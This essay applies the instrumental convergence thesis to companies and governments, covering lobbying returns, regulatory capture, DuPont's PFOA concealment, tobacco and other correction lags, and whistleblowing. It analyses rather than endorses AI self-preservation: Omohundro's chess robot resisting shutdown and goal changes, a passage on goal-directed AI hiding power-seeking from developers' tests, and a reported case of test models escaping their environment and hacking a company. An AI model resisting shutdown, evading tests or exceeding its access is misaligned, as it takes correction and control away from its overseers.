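In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described tendencies that advanced AI systems of any design would have "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same subject, he gave the example of a robot built only to play chess. Being switched off would stop it from playing, so a robot that can foresee this has a reason to prevent it. It also has a reason to take over other computers, which would help it play better, and to stop anyone from changing its goal.

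The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the instrumental convergence thesis, the term Stross later applied to companies. Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as means that help with a wide range of final goals. An agent with an open-ended goal would often also have a reason to remove threats to itself. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because an agent can have these reasons without feeling an urge. Most people, for example, have no drive to file their tax returns but do so because trouble with the authorities would interfere with their plans.

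If Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis applies to institutions, they should gather resources, resist closure, protect their goals and weaken anyone who could correct them. A company's conduct toward regulators, buyers and voters is a better test of this than its pursuit of money, since profit is already its goal. Bostrom also allowed for exceptions that fit companies well. An agent may change its goals to win a partner's trust, and one that faces rivals of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile.

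### Returns to lobbying

In 2004 Congress gave multinational companies a one-time tax cut, from 35 percent to just over 5 percent, on profits they brought back to the United States, according to the radio station KALW (2012). *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) compared companies' tax savings with their lobbying spending and found a return of more than $220 for every dollar spent. The companies spent $283 million on lobbying and gained $62 billion, according to a blog post about the research, *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009). The drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009).

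This calculation credits lobbying with the whole tax saving, as though the law had no chance without it. If the lobbying raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, the expected gain would be 1 percent of $62 billion, or $620 million, about $2.20 for each dollar spent. Stephen Mazza considered the estimate conservative because it counted all the companies' tax lobbying in the period, but that matters much less than crediting lobbying with the whole saving. He told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether such returns are normal.

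Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, collected 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, of which 45 became law. She followed each policy from bill to bill, because a policy can fail in one bill and pass in another. A solar energy tax credit, for example, was part of an energy bill that failed, then passed as part of the financial industry bailout.

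Kang estimated that lobbying changed the average policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points, and that competing groups cancelled out about a fifth of lobbying's direct effects. A group lobbying alone would have had to spend at least $3 million to move a policy's chance by 1.2 points. But a policy was worth more than $500 million on average to a group it affected, so a 1.2-point change was worth about $6 million. The estimated average returns on lobbying were 137 to 152 percent.

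To estimate these returns, Kang had to infer how much each group spent on each policy, because disclosure reports don't break down total spending by policy. She assumed that each group spends until another dollar would bring back only a dollar, so her results cannot show that energy companies plan their lobbying well. Kang also points out that well-equipped lobbies may keep some policies off the agenda, which her figures would miss.

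Companies can also seek influence through gifts that never appear in lobbying records. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) studied the charitable foundations of large American companies. A foundation tended to give more to charities in a politician's district when the politician sat on committees that handled issues the company lobbied on. Its gifts to the district fell when the politician left Congress, and later recovered. Donations from political action committees (PACs), through which a company's managers give money to candidates, followed much the same pattern.

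To estimate how much of this charity was political, Bertrand and her coauthors assumed that all PAC giving was political. When a politician's committees covered 10 percent more of a company's issues, the company's PAC gave about 6.4 percent more, and its foundation gave about 0.4 percent more to charities in the politician's district. The ratio of the unrounded figures implies that 6.3 percent of corporate charity was political, or about $1.13 billion in 2014. The estimate would double if committee seats raised the value of PAC donations to companies by twice as much as they raised the value of charitable gifts. The dollar figure is uncertain, but the timing of the gifts is hard to explain without a political motive, because a representative's new committee seat doesn't make local charities more deserving.

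### Why companies do not spend more

If influence pays this well, companies should buy much more of it than they do. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that it remained thirty years later. Defense companies and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defense contracts. Two-fifths of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC. A PAC could give a candidate up to $10,000 in each two-year election cycle, but the average contribution was $1,700.

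Ansolabehere and colleagues also found little relationship between contributions and legislators' votes after accounting for differences between legislators and between their constituents. They suggested that people give mostly as a form of consumption, because they value taking part in politics. This is convincing for the 21 million Americans who gave an average of about $115, but less so for companies' lobbying, which costs more. The figures from Bertrand and colleagues imply that federal lobbying cost about $3.2 billion in 2014, roughly seven times what PACs gave to candidates.

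Even that was tiny beside a federal budget of about $3.5 trillion. If an extra dollar of lobbying buys very little, as Kang's model implies, a company can earn a good average return and still have no reason to spend more. It can also let others do the lobbying, since the 2004 tax break was open to companies that had never lobbied for it. Inattention may matter too, since store chains that gave up millions of dollars by charging the same price everywhere could easily overlook a profitable favor in Washington.

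### Regulatory capture

Influence is most dangerous when it weakens the people who are supposed to correct a company. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. The idea owes much to the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which claimed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits most from it. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

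George Stigler asked why American oil companies had wanted import limits that cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the companies. He answered that refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer to the business. He expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep newcomers out. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

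Stigler also looked at the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. States set looser limits where farms had more trucks and where railroads carried freight over longer distances, where trucks competed less well. But states with better roads also set looser limits, as one would expect from officials who wanted to protect roads from damage. Stigler's evidence therefore fits a mixture of private pressure and public interest better than his general claim. Fifty years after the article was published, a critic in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among its weaknesses.

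Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this and did something that could plausibly have caused it. The railroads' part in the Texas limits is good evidence of intent, but Stigler did not work out which limit would have served the public best. Intent is usually the hardest part to prove, because it depends on internal papers like those that lawsuits uncovered about DuPont and its regulators.

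The standard is useful because a rule can protect both the public and large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can afford to prove a new drug safe and effective much more easily than small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 had a similar effect and led many smaller banks to close or sell. These side effects are harmful, but they do not show that big companies designed the rules.

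Regulatory capture can also end. Alfred Kahn took over the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977 and loosened its control of fares and routes. Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, although most large airlines had opposed it, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

### Growth and survival

An agency chairman who helps to abolish the agency does not fit easily with the economist William Niskanen's theory of bureaucracy. Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials try to maximize their agency's budget because a bigger budget brings them pay, prestige and power. They can do this because they know what their work costs and the legislature does not.

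Suppose a food-safety agency can carry out inspections for $600 each. The first is worth $1,000 to the public, and each further one is worth $10 less than the one before. About 40 inspections would be best, because any further inspection would be worth less than it costs, and the public's net gain would be about $8,000. But the agency offers the legislature 80 inspections for $48,000 or none at all. The 80 are worth about $48,000 in total, so the legislature loses nothing by accepting. The agency ends up twice the ideal size, and the public gains almost nothing.

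A legislature that asked for the price of 40 inspections could defeat this offer. The evidence on officials' motives is mixed too. *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991), edited by André Blais and Stéphane Dion, found that agencies usually request larger budgets but that growth does little for officials' careers. Patrick Dunleavy argued in the same year that senior officials prefer interesting policy work in a small office to running a big department. This would explain why many British officials accepted reforms that moved routine work elsewhere. Niskanen's model is a good account of how an agency can exploit what it knows, but it is less reliable as a description of what officials want.

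Agencies often last a long time. Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 were still there in 1973. But his sample favors durable organizations, because it includes only those that had already lasted until 1923. David Lewis found that 62 percent of federal agencies created after 1946 had closed by 1997.

*The mortality of companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) covers more than 25,000 listed North American companies between 1950 and 2009. The share that remained after t years was roughly e^(−λt), with λ at about 0.066, so about 6.4 percent disappeared each year and half were gone after ten and a half years. A company's age made almost no difference to its chance of disappearing. If companies became steadily better at protecting themselves, older ones should have disappeared less often.

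However, many of these companies had merged or sold themselves, which need not count as failure. A company that accepts a high bid may achieve its goal by ceasing to exist, unlike a chess robot, which can no longer pursue its goal once it is switched off.

Companies also pay out resources that a power-seeking agent would keep. William Lazonick calculated in 2014 that 449 large American companies had spent 54 percent of their earnings over a decade buying back their own shares and another 37 percent on dividends. The net outflow was smaller because companies also raise money by issuing shares. Jensen argued in 1986 that managers would rather spend spare cash on growth, even when it loses money, and that owners have to force them to pay it out. If he was right, large payouts suggest that owners can restrain managers who want to expand.

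Institutions do not always protect their goals, either. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded in 1938 to fight polio, turned to preventing birth defects after vaccines had nearly eliminated the disease in the United States. A system whose only goal was to fight polio would have had little left to do, but the charity still had staff and volunteers and was good at raising money. Companies seem to protect profit more carefully, as the Business Roundtable's signatories did when shareholders asked them to act on their promise.

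### AI companies in politics

AI companies began to spend heavily on politics only recently. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent more than $26 million, much of it on matters other than AI, but that was only about 0.013 percent of its revenue. This fits Tullock's puzzle, which is that firms spend little on lobbying compared with what they stand to gain from it.

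Election spending grew faster. Leading the Future, a group that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group favors national AI rules over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI rules. The two groups may partly cancel each other out, as rival energy lobbies did.

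In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Stigler would have suspected a company that welcomes regulation of trying to keep out newcomers. That explanation fits SB 53 poorly, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But Anthropic already published safety plans, so it had to change little, and less than rivals that did not. Its support is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a rule that stopped it from doing something profitable. Opposing state laws is also weak evidence that a company wants to escape all correction, because following fifty sets of rules would be expensive.

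### Planning, private interests and selection

Some of this behavior looks like planning in pursuit of the organization's goal. The best evidence is the study of corporate charity, which compared the same foundation's gifts to the same district as its representative's committee assignments changed. Someone apparently noticed which politicians mattered and adjusted the giving, so the pattern could appear without companies that gave differently going out of business.

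Managers' private interests better explain other cases, including unprofitable growth and poison pills that cost shareholders money. They may also explain some of the charitable giving for political ends, since shareholders can hardly see its purpose. The March of Dimes is another such case, although the people who kept it going may have sincerely wanted to help children.

Selection could produce power-seeking organizations without anyone planning it, because if companies that ignored politics tended to fail, the survivors would be politically active. This selection seems fairly weak among large companies. Many of the largest American companies did well without a PAC, and older listed companies were no safer than young ones. Selection does affect which stories people hear, because lobbying campaigns that achieve nothing rarely become famous.

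Planning is the explanation that applies most directly to AI. A system that has a lasting goal and can foresee being switched off has the same reason to resist as Omohundro's chess robot. It might also lack the inattention and internal quarrels that limit companies, and it might not face rivals strong enough to cancel out its efforts. This argument depends on training producing systems with lasting goals, and we cannot learn from companies' political record whether it will. Managers' private interests apply least, since an AI has no salary or career to protect, but they still affect the people who run AI companies.

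Selection also applies to AI systems, but in a different form. Omohundro observed that markets and evolution put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors already exploit, while a self-improving AI could look for weaknesses that nobody had found yet. Developers also select, because training keeps whatever scores well and they can copy the result exactly. This could accidentally favor influence-seeking, as in Christiano's darker scenario. But developers choose what to reward, and nobody has comparable control over which companies survive. Developers could therefore select against power-seeking if their tests can detect it in a system that has a reason to hide it.

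## Companies that caused mass harm, and how long correction took

Lawsuits against DuPont uncovered thousands of internal documents about PFOA, a chemical the company used in making Teflon, the coating on nonstick pans. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), Shapira and Zingales used these documents to work out whether polluting made financial sense for shareholders. They concluded that it probably did, even though preventing most of the pollution would have been cheap.

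### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont began using PFOA in 1951 at a West Virginia plant on the Ohio River. By the early 1960s its chief toxicologist had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1978 a company doctor noticed signs of liver trouble in workers' blood. By the end of the 1970s DuPont knew that PFOA does not break down in nature and builds up in the body.

In 1981 DuPont's supplier, 3M, reported that rat fetuses exposed to PFOA had developed defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont then monitored seven pregnant workers, and two of their babies had defects in the same places. Seven births are too few to prove a cause, but DuPont took the result seriously enough to move women out of the unit. It did not tell the authorities or the people living nearby.

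In 1984 DuPont sent employees to quietly collect tap water from homes and public fountains around the plant, and the samples contained PFOA. The heads of its business units met that May to consider whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They understood that the company's medical and legal departments favored stopping, but they decided to carry on, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

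In 2013, DuPont stopped using PFOA, 29 years after it found the chemical in tap water. In 2012, an independent panel of scientists had linked the company's PFOA emissions to six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

### The deterrence inequality

Suppose preventing the pollution costs C today. If the company pollutes, it has a probability π of being caught, and it would then pay a penalty S after T years. At an interest rate r, a company that cares only about its shareholders' money will pollute when

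π × S / (1 + r)ᵀ < C.

The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, according to a memo on the 1984 meeting. At an interest rate of 5.6 percent after inflation, the present value of building it and running it indefinitely would have been about $19 million in 1984 money ($1 million + $1 million/0.056).

Shapira and Zingales estimated the penalty by assuming that DuPont could foresee everything it would pay up to 2017. They discounted these payments at 9.8 percent, the interest rate on safe government debt in 1984.

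| Year | Penalty | Amount paid | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | under $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Lawsuit over drinking water | $107 million | $15 million |
| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | $350 million | $49 million |
| 2005 | Federal settlement for withholding information | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 lawsuits | $670 million | $31 million |
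| | Total | about $1.14 billion | about $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million. Since $19 million is 19 percent of that, polluting was more profitable if DuPont's chance of being caught was below 19 percent. If DuPont had expected to pay the whole $1.14 billion at once, with no delay, the incinerator would have been worth buying at any chance of being caught above 2 percent.

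The damage to the public was much larger than $19 million. Shapira and Zingales put it at $369 million or more in 1984 money, counting only the six diseases among 70,000 people who lived nearby. Teflon was worth about $1.1 billion in future profits, so giving up PFOA would have been expensive for DuPont. With the incinerator, it could have kept almost all of that profit and prevented much of the illness.

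It is less certain that the chance of being caught was really below 19 percent. Catching DuPont depended on remarkable luck. A farming family whose cattle had died used a family connection to find Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. One of DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realizing that the company's servers kept them. Bilott's team then used settlement money to pay residents $400 each to take a blood test and give an interview, and the resulting study allowed the scientists to link PFOA to disease.

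If each of these four events had a 50 percent chance, the chance of all four happening was about 6 percent. That figure understates DuPont's chance of being caught, because it ignores other ways this could have happened. Companies rarely reported dangerous chemicals, which is a better reason to think the chance was low. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered a partial amnesty in 1991, companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years.

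In 2023 DuPont and two related companies also agreed to pay American water systems $1.185 billion over PFOA and similar chemicals. Including all of this money lowers the break-even chance only to about 15 percent, because a payment 39 years away was worth so little in 1984.

None of the papers shows that executives made this calculation. The 1984 memo recorded a consensus that long exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard, though the memo left out key findings. The inequality explains why a profit-seeking company had little reason to look harder at the danger, but it doesn't show what each person at the meeting believed.

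### Why lawsuits, regulators and reputation failed together

At DuPont, lawsuits, regulation and the fear of a bad reputation failed together, so none made up for the weaknesses of the others. This happened largely because all three depended on information that the company controlled.

People could not sue over a chemical they had never heard of. DuPont also avoided producing evidence that might help them. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study PFOA exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued".

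Regulators knew little more than the neighbors did. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, treated chemicals already on the market as safe unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk, and most of that evidence had to come from the companies. DuPont's own safety guideline for drinking water was 1 part per billion. When it found higher levels near the plant, it raised the guideline to 150. Later, a state official who had signed an agreement with DuPont went to work for the consultants DuPont had hired to carry it out.

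The delay protected executives' reputations as well as the company's money. By 2003, when the national press took up the story, 19 of the 29 people who were directors in 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched news coverage and found none that blamed any of the 29 for PFOA. Locally, DuPont was the largest employer and an important advertiser. People walked out of restaurants when the farming family came in.

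### Tobacco, leaded gasoline, asbestos and opioids

In 1950, outside researchers published the first solid evidence that cigarettes were dangerous, and cigarette makers started trying to discredit it almost immediately, according to *Social Studies of Science and denialism*. In 1953 the heads of rival American companies met at a New York hotel to plan a joint response, and the following January they told newspaper readers that they believed their products were not injurious to health. By then the companies had documented many carcinogens in cigarette smoke, according to court findings quoted in the Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States* (2010). The department was a party to the case, but the companies did not challenge the facts on appeal, and the appeals court upheld the finding of fraud.

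In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), trial judge Gladys Kessler found that scientists reached a consensus only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. In the decade before the report, the companies were exaggerating a doubt that some honest scientists shared, but after 1964 they no longer had that excuse. Voluntary agreements did little to restrain them. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document which shows that tobacco companies knew this and promoted the agreements to keep binding rules away. Few outsiders saw such documents until a leak in 1994 and a legal settlement in 1998 that released millions more (Smith and McDaniel 2016, *The Policy Dystopia Model*).

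Leaded gasoline had an even longer history. In 1922 Pierre du Pont, DuPont's chairman, wrote in a letter that the lead additive was very poisonous if absorbed through the skin, and a government scientist warned the same year that it could endanger public health. Several refinery workers died in 1924. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good reason for a ban but asked for more research, which the government left mostly to industry. For about forty years the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry.

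British government inspectors reported in 1930 that asbestos dust had scarred the lungs of about a quarter of the workers they examined. In 1935 the president of an American asbestos company wrote to another company's lawyer that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off they would be.

Prescription opioids have the shortest history of the four. Purdue Pharma launched the painkiller OxyContin in 1996, and a federal prosecutor in Maine wrote to doctors about its abuse in 2000. In 2007 a company affiliated with Purdue pleaded guilty to marketing the drug as less addictive than other opioids, with intent to defraud or mislead.

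The table gives each product's US correction lag, which is the time between the first credible warning and an effective stop.

| | Tobacco | Leaded gasoline | Asbestos | Prescription opioids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1950 | 1922 | 1930 | 2000 |
| Internal knowledge | By 1954 | 1922 | By 1935 | Between 1996 and 2001 |
| Effective restriction | 1998 settlement limiting marketing | 1986 limit that cut lead by about 90 percent | Use down more than 90 percent by 1990; ban in 2024 | 2016 guideline on prescribing |
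| Correction lag | 48 years | 64 years | 60 years, or 94 to the ban | 16 years |
| Estimated deaths | Over 20 million Americans, 1964–2014 | Over 1.2 million a year worldwide, avoided by ending its use | Over 200,000 a year worldwide | Nearly 280,000 Americans, 1999–2021 |
| What reduced the harm | Public warnings, taxes, smoking bans, lawsuits | Catalytic converters, which lead ruins; studies of children's blood | Lawsuits that bankrupted manufacturers; workplace limits | Prescribing rules, prosecutions, lawsuits |

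The death estimates come, in column order, from the Surgeon General, the United Nations Environment Programme, the World Health Organization and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They cover different places and periods, so they cannot be used to rank the four products. The opioid figure includes every overdose death involving a prescription opioid, regardless of who made the drug or how the person got it.

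The dates of restriction are matters of judgment. American smoking had been falling for decades before the 1998 settlement, and the tobacco companies began evading it almost as soon as they had signed it, according to the Department of Justice. In 2006 Judge Kessler ordered them to publish corrections of their false claims, but appeals delayed the advertisements until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. With opioids, part of the harm shifted to heroin. After Purdue made OxyContin harder to crush and inject in 2010, heroin deaths rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been highest, the economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula found in 2018.

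### Two faster corrections

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. From 1959 the company received reports of nerve damage in adults, but it kept selling the drug. In November 1961 a pediatrician, Widukind Lenz, warned Grünenthal that thalidomide appeared to cause severe birth defects. The company withdrew it in West Germany less than two weeks later, after a newspaper reported his suspicions. Thalidomide injured roughly 10,000 children worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth.

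In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after the warning. Rich countries had largely stopped making them by 1996, about 22 years after the warning.

DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, disputed the science for years before supporting international limits in 1986 and promising in 1988 to stop making the chemicals. Shapira and Zingales note that the Wall Street Journal's obituary of Richard Heckert, chief executive from 1986 to 1989, praised him for the decision to stop. While he ran the company, it was also releasing PFOA into a river without telling anyone. It is therefore hard to explain DuPont's different conduct in the two cases by its character,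 and the cases differed in several other ways.

One difference was how easily people could see the harm. Satellites and instruments in Antarctica could measure the loss of ozone. Thalidomide caused limb defects that were otherwise very rare, and they appeared within months of a mother taking the drug. Deaths from asbestos and cigarettes usually come decades after first exposure, often from diseases that unexposed people also get.

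Substitutes also helped speed correction, since patients could take other sedatives and DuPont expected to sell replacements for CFCs. But having an alternative does not guarantee a quick correction. Engineers in the 1920s knew that ethanol could replace lead in gasoline, and DuPont could have burned its PFOA waste for $1 million a year.

How much companies stood to lose from a ban also affected how long correction took. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, and a few large companies made most of the world's supply, so governments could bargain with them. Tobacco companies depended on cigarettes and Purdue depended on OxyContin, so a real correction threatened their survival. The people harmed by thalidomide were also relatively easy to identify, whereas a person with kidney cancer near the West Virginia plant had no way of knowing that thousands of neighbors might have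 a claim against the same company.

Control of information probably best explains why some corrections took longer than others. University scientists discovered the threat to the ozone layer, and doctors in several countries could see what thalidomide had done, so no company could keep either finding secret. DuPont, by contrast, had nearly all the evidence about PFOA. Still, the tobacco case shows that publishing the evidence may not be enough when a company can afford to dispute it for decades. We cannot tell from six products and one chemical how much each difference contributed, because several of them usually occur together.

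### Profit, ignorance and secrecy in government

These cases are well known because the harm was severe, so they cannot show how often profitable companies cause mass harm or how long correction usually takes. A fair estimate would require following a random sample of the about 85,000 chemicals on the American market and including warnings that turned out to be false. The known cases can also understate the problem, since nobody can include a harm that a company has successfully hidden. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because its reputation made serious misconduct seem unlikely, which makes it a good test of reputation but not a typical case.

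Ignorance explains some of the harm, especially at the beginning. DuPont did not know in 1951 that PFOA was dangerous, and Grünenthal did not know in 1957 that thalidomide would deform children, though it had not tested the drug properly. But profit can also be to blame for harm done before a company knew of the danger, because companies decide what to find out. DuPont was still uncertain about PFOA in 1991 partly because its executives had refused to pay for the study.

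Some of the harm would have continued even if companies had told the truth, because nicotine is addictive and many people who know the risks continue to smoke. Governments were sometimes slow to act even when they had the evidence. In 1960 Australia's health minister released findings that linked smoking to cancer but called the matter "one for private decision", according to *Promoting smoking and fighting cancer in Australian migrant newspapers, 1930–60*. A state-owned company in China makes more than two-fifths of the world's cigarettes, and the government earns a great deal of revenue from them.

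State organizations without shareholders have also concealed dangers. Soviet engineers learned in 1983 that lowering the control rods into one type of reactor could briefly increase its power. They neither fixed the flaw nor properly warned the operators before it contributed to the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, according to a 1992 report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In Britain, an official inquiry concluded in 2024 that NHS treatment had infected more than 30,000 people with HIV or hepatitis, mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the government and the health service had hidden much of the truth to save face and money. Companies had supplied some of the contaminated blood products, but the officials who misled patients for decades did not profit from doing so.

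## Exit, voice and conscience: how people inside institutions restrain them

In 1984, the heads of DuPont's business units went against the company's own medical and legal departments and decided to keep using PFOA. Employees who disagree with such a decision can leave, argue against it or refuse to help carry it out. Any of these responses can restrain an organization when laws and lawsuits have failed to, though often none of them does.

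In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Albert Hirschman (1970) called leaving an organization exit and complaining to it voice, and applied the terms to customers and citizens as well as employees. Exit signals to an organization that something is wrong, but it also removes the people most likely to complain. Nigeria's railways, for example, stayed bad even though shippers could switch to trucks. The customers who cared most about good service switched, and the government covered the losses, so managers felt little pressure from either complaints or lost revenue.

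Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice more time to work, but it can also keep people in place after voice has failed. Hirschman observed that American officials were extremely reluctant to resign in protest against policies they opposed. When a known dissenter stays, his colleagues can learn to hear him out politely and then ignore him.

Conscience here means refusing to carry out an order, as when a soldier stays in the army but refuses to fire. Neither "exit" nor "voice" quite covers this case.

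All three restraints work only while the organization needs the person. A resignation puts little pressure on a company that can quickly fill the job. Managers listen to a complaint partly because they want to keep the employee or need what she knows. A refusal stops an order only if nobody else will carry it out.

Suppose five employees each have a 60 percent chance of refusing an order and decide independently. If the order needs all five, the chance that it is carried out is about 1 percent (0.4⁵). If any one of them can do it alone, the boss can keep asking, and the chance that someone agrees is about 92 percent (1 − 0.6⁵). In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other officers took them in. Two years later, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament during an attempted coup. The plotters had few other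 forces they could trust, and the coup collapsed within days.

### Employees who expose fraud

Employees can also take a complaint outside the organization. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's main regulator of financial markets. The companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of these cases may not have been fraud.

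Employees learn about fraud through their ordinary work, while outsiders have to go looking for it. But exposing it often harms their careers. More than a third of the employees who exposed fraud hid their identity. Of those whose names became known, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Many told reporters, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't." By contrast, none of the journalists who broke such stories moved to a worse job within a year, while 12 percent of comparable colleagues did.

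Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the federal government can collect 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. These rewards are often available in health care, because the government pays for much of it, and employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. The rewards don't seem to have simply encouraged baseless accusations, since Dyck and colleagues found that weak lawsuits were less common in health care than in other industries. They found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect, although their data end too soon after the law to test it well.

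In about a third of the cases, these employees seem to have acted to avoid legal trouble of their own rather than from conscience. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet. Many probably did, because a large fraud usually needs several people's help.

### A letter and some resignations at AI companies

In July 2026 about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, much like a fish farmer on Alexander's lake.

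The open letter from frontier lab employees is an unusual example of voice because some of the bosses signed it too. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Some signatories had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without believing that AI development should slow down now. This probably attracted more signatures, but it also means that signing did not commit people to much.

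*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development. But OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, so the employees' letter may have had little to do with his remark. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who now works at a rival, thought the letter would help establish that many people in the industry shared the concern. That may make later cooperation easier, but the letter did not oblige any company to slow down.

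The economist Zoë Hitzig chose exit, resigning from OpenAI in February 2026 as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, but her departure did not stop the test. She wrote in the New York Times that she feared advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot.

An earlier exit achieved more. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them. It probably helped that current staff, whom the company needed to keep, faced the same terms.

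Employees' threat to quit can be much more powerful when nearly all of them join in. OpenAI's employees used this threat to help bring Altman back in 2023, but in doing so they defeated the board that was supposed to restrain the company, so employees' power does not always serve the public.

### A restraint nobody designed

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they cannot run without them. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because their work is necessary. About 60 percent of American output goes to workers, whose spending gives companies a reason to make what workers want. A government needs taxpayers who are healthy and educated enough to be productive, and police and soldiers who will obey it. Nobody set up these dependencies as a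 safeguard, and they are easy to overlook because no society has ever been without them.

If AI could do most of this work, companies and governments would keep their goals but lose one of their reasons to look after people. Competition would make the change hard to resist, as in Critch's scenario. Taxing the AI companies and sharing out the money would help people pay their bills, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

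Their best evidence comes from rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. These governments tend to be less answerable to the public. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Good institutions can therefore survive for decades after a government comes to depend less on its citizens' taxes, though Norway still needs its citizens to staff its schools, courts and army.

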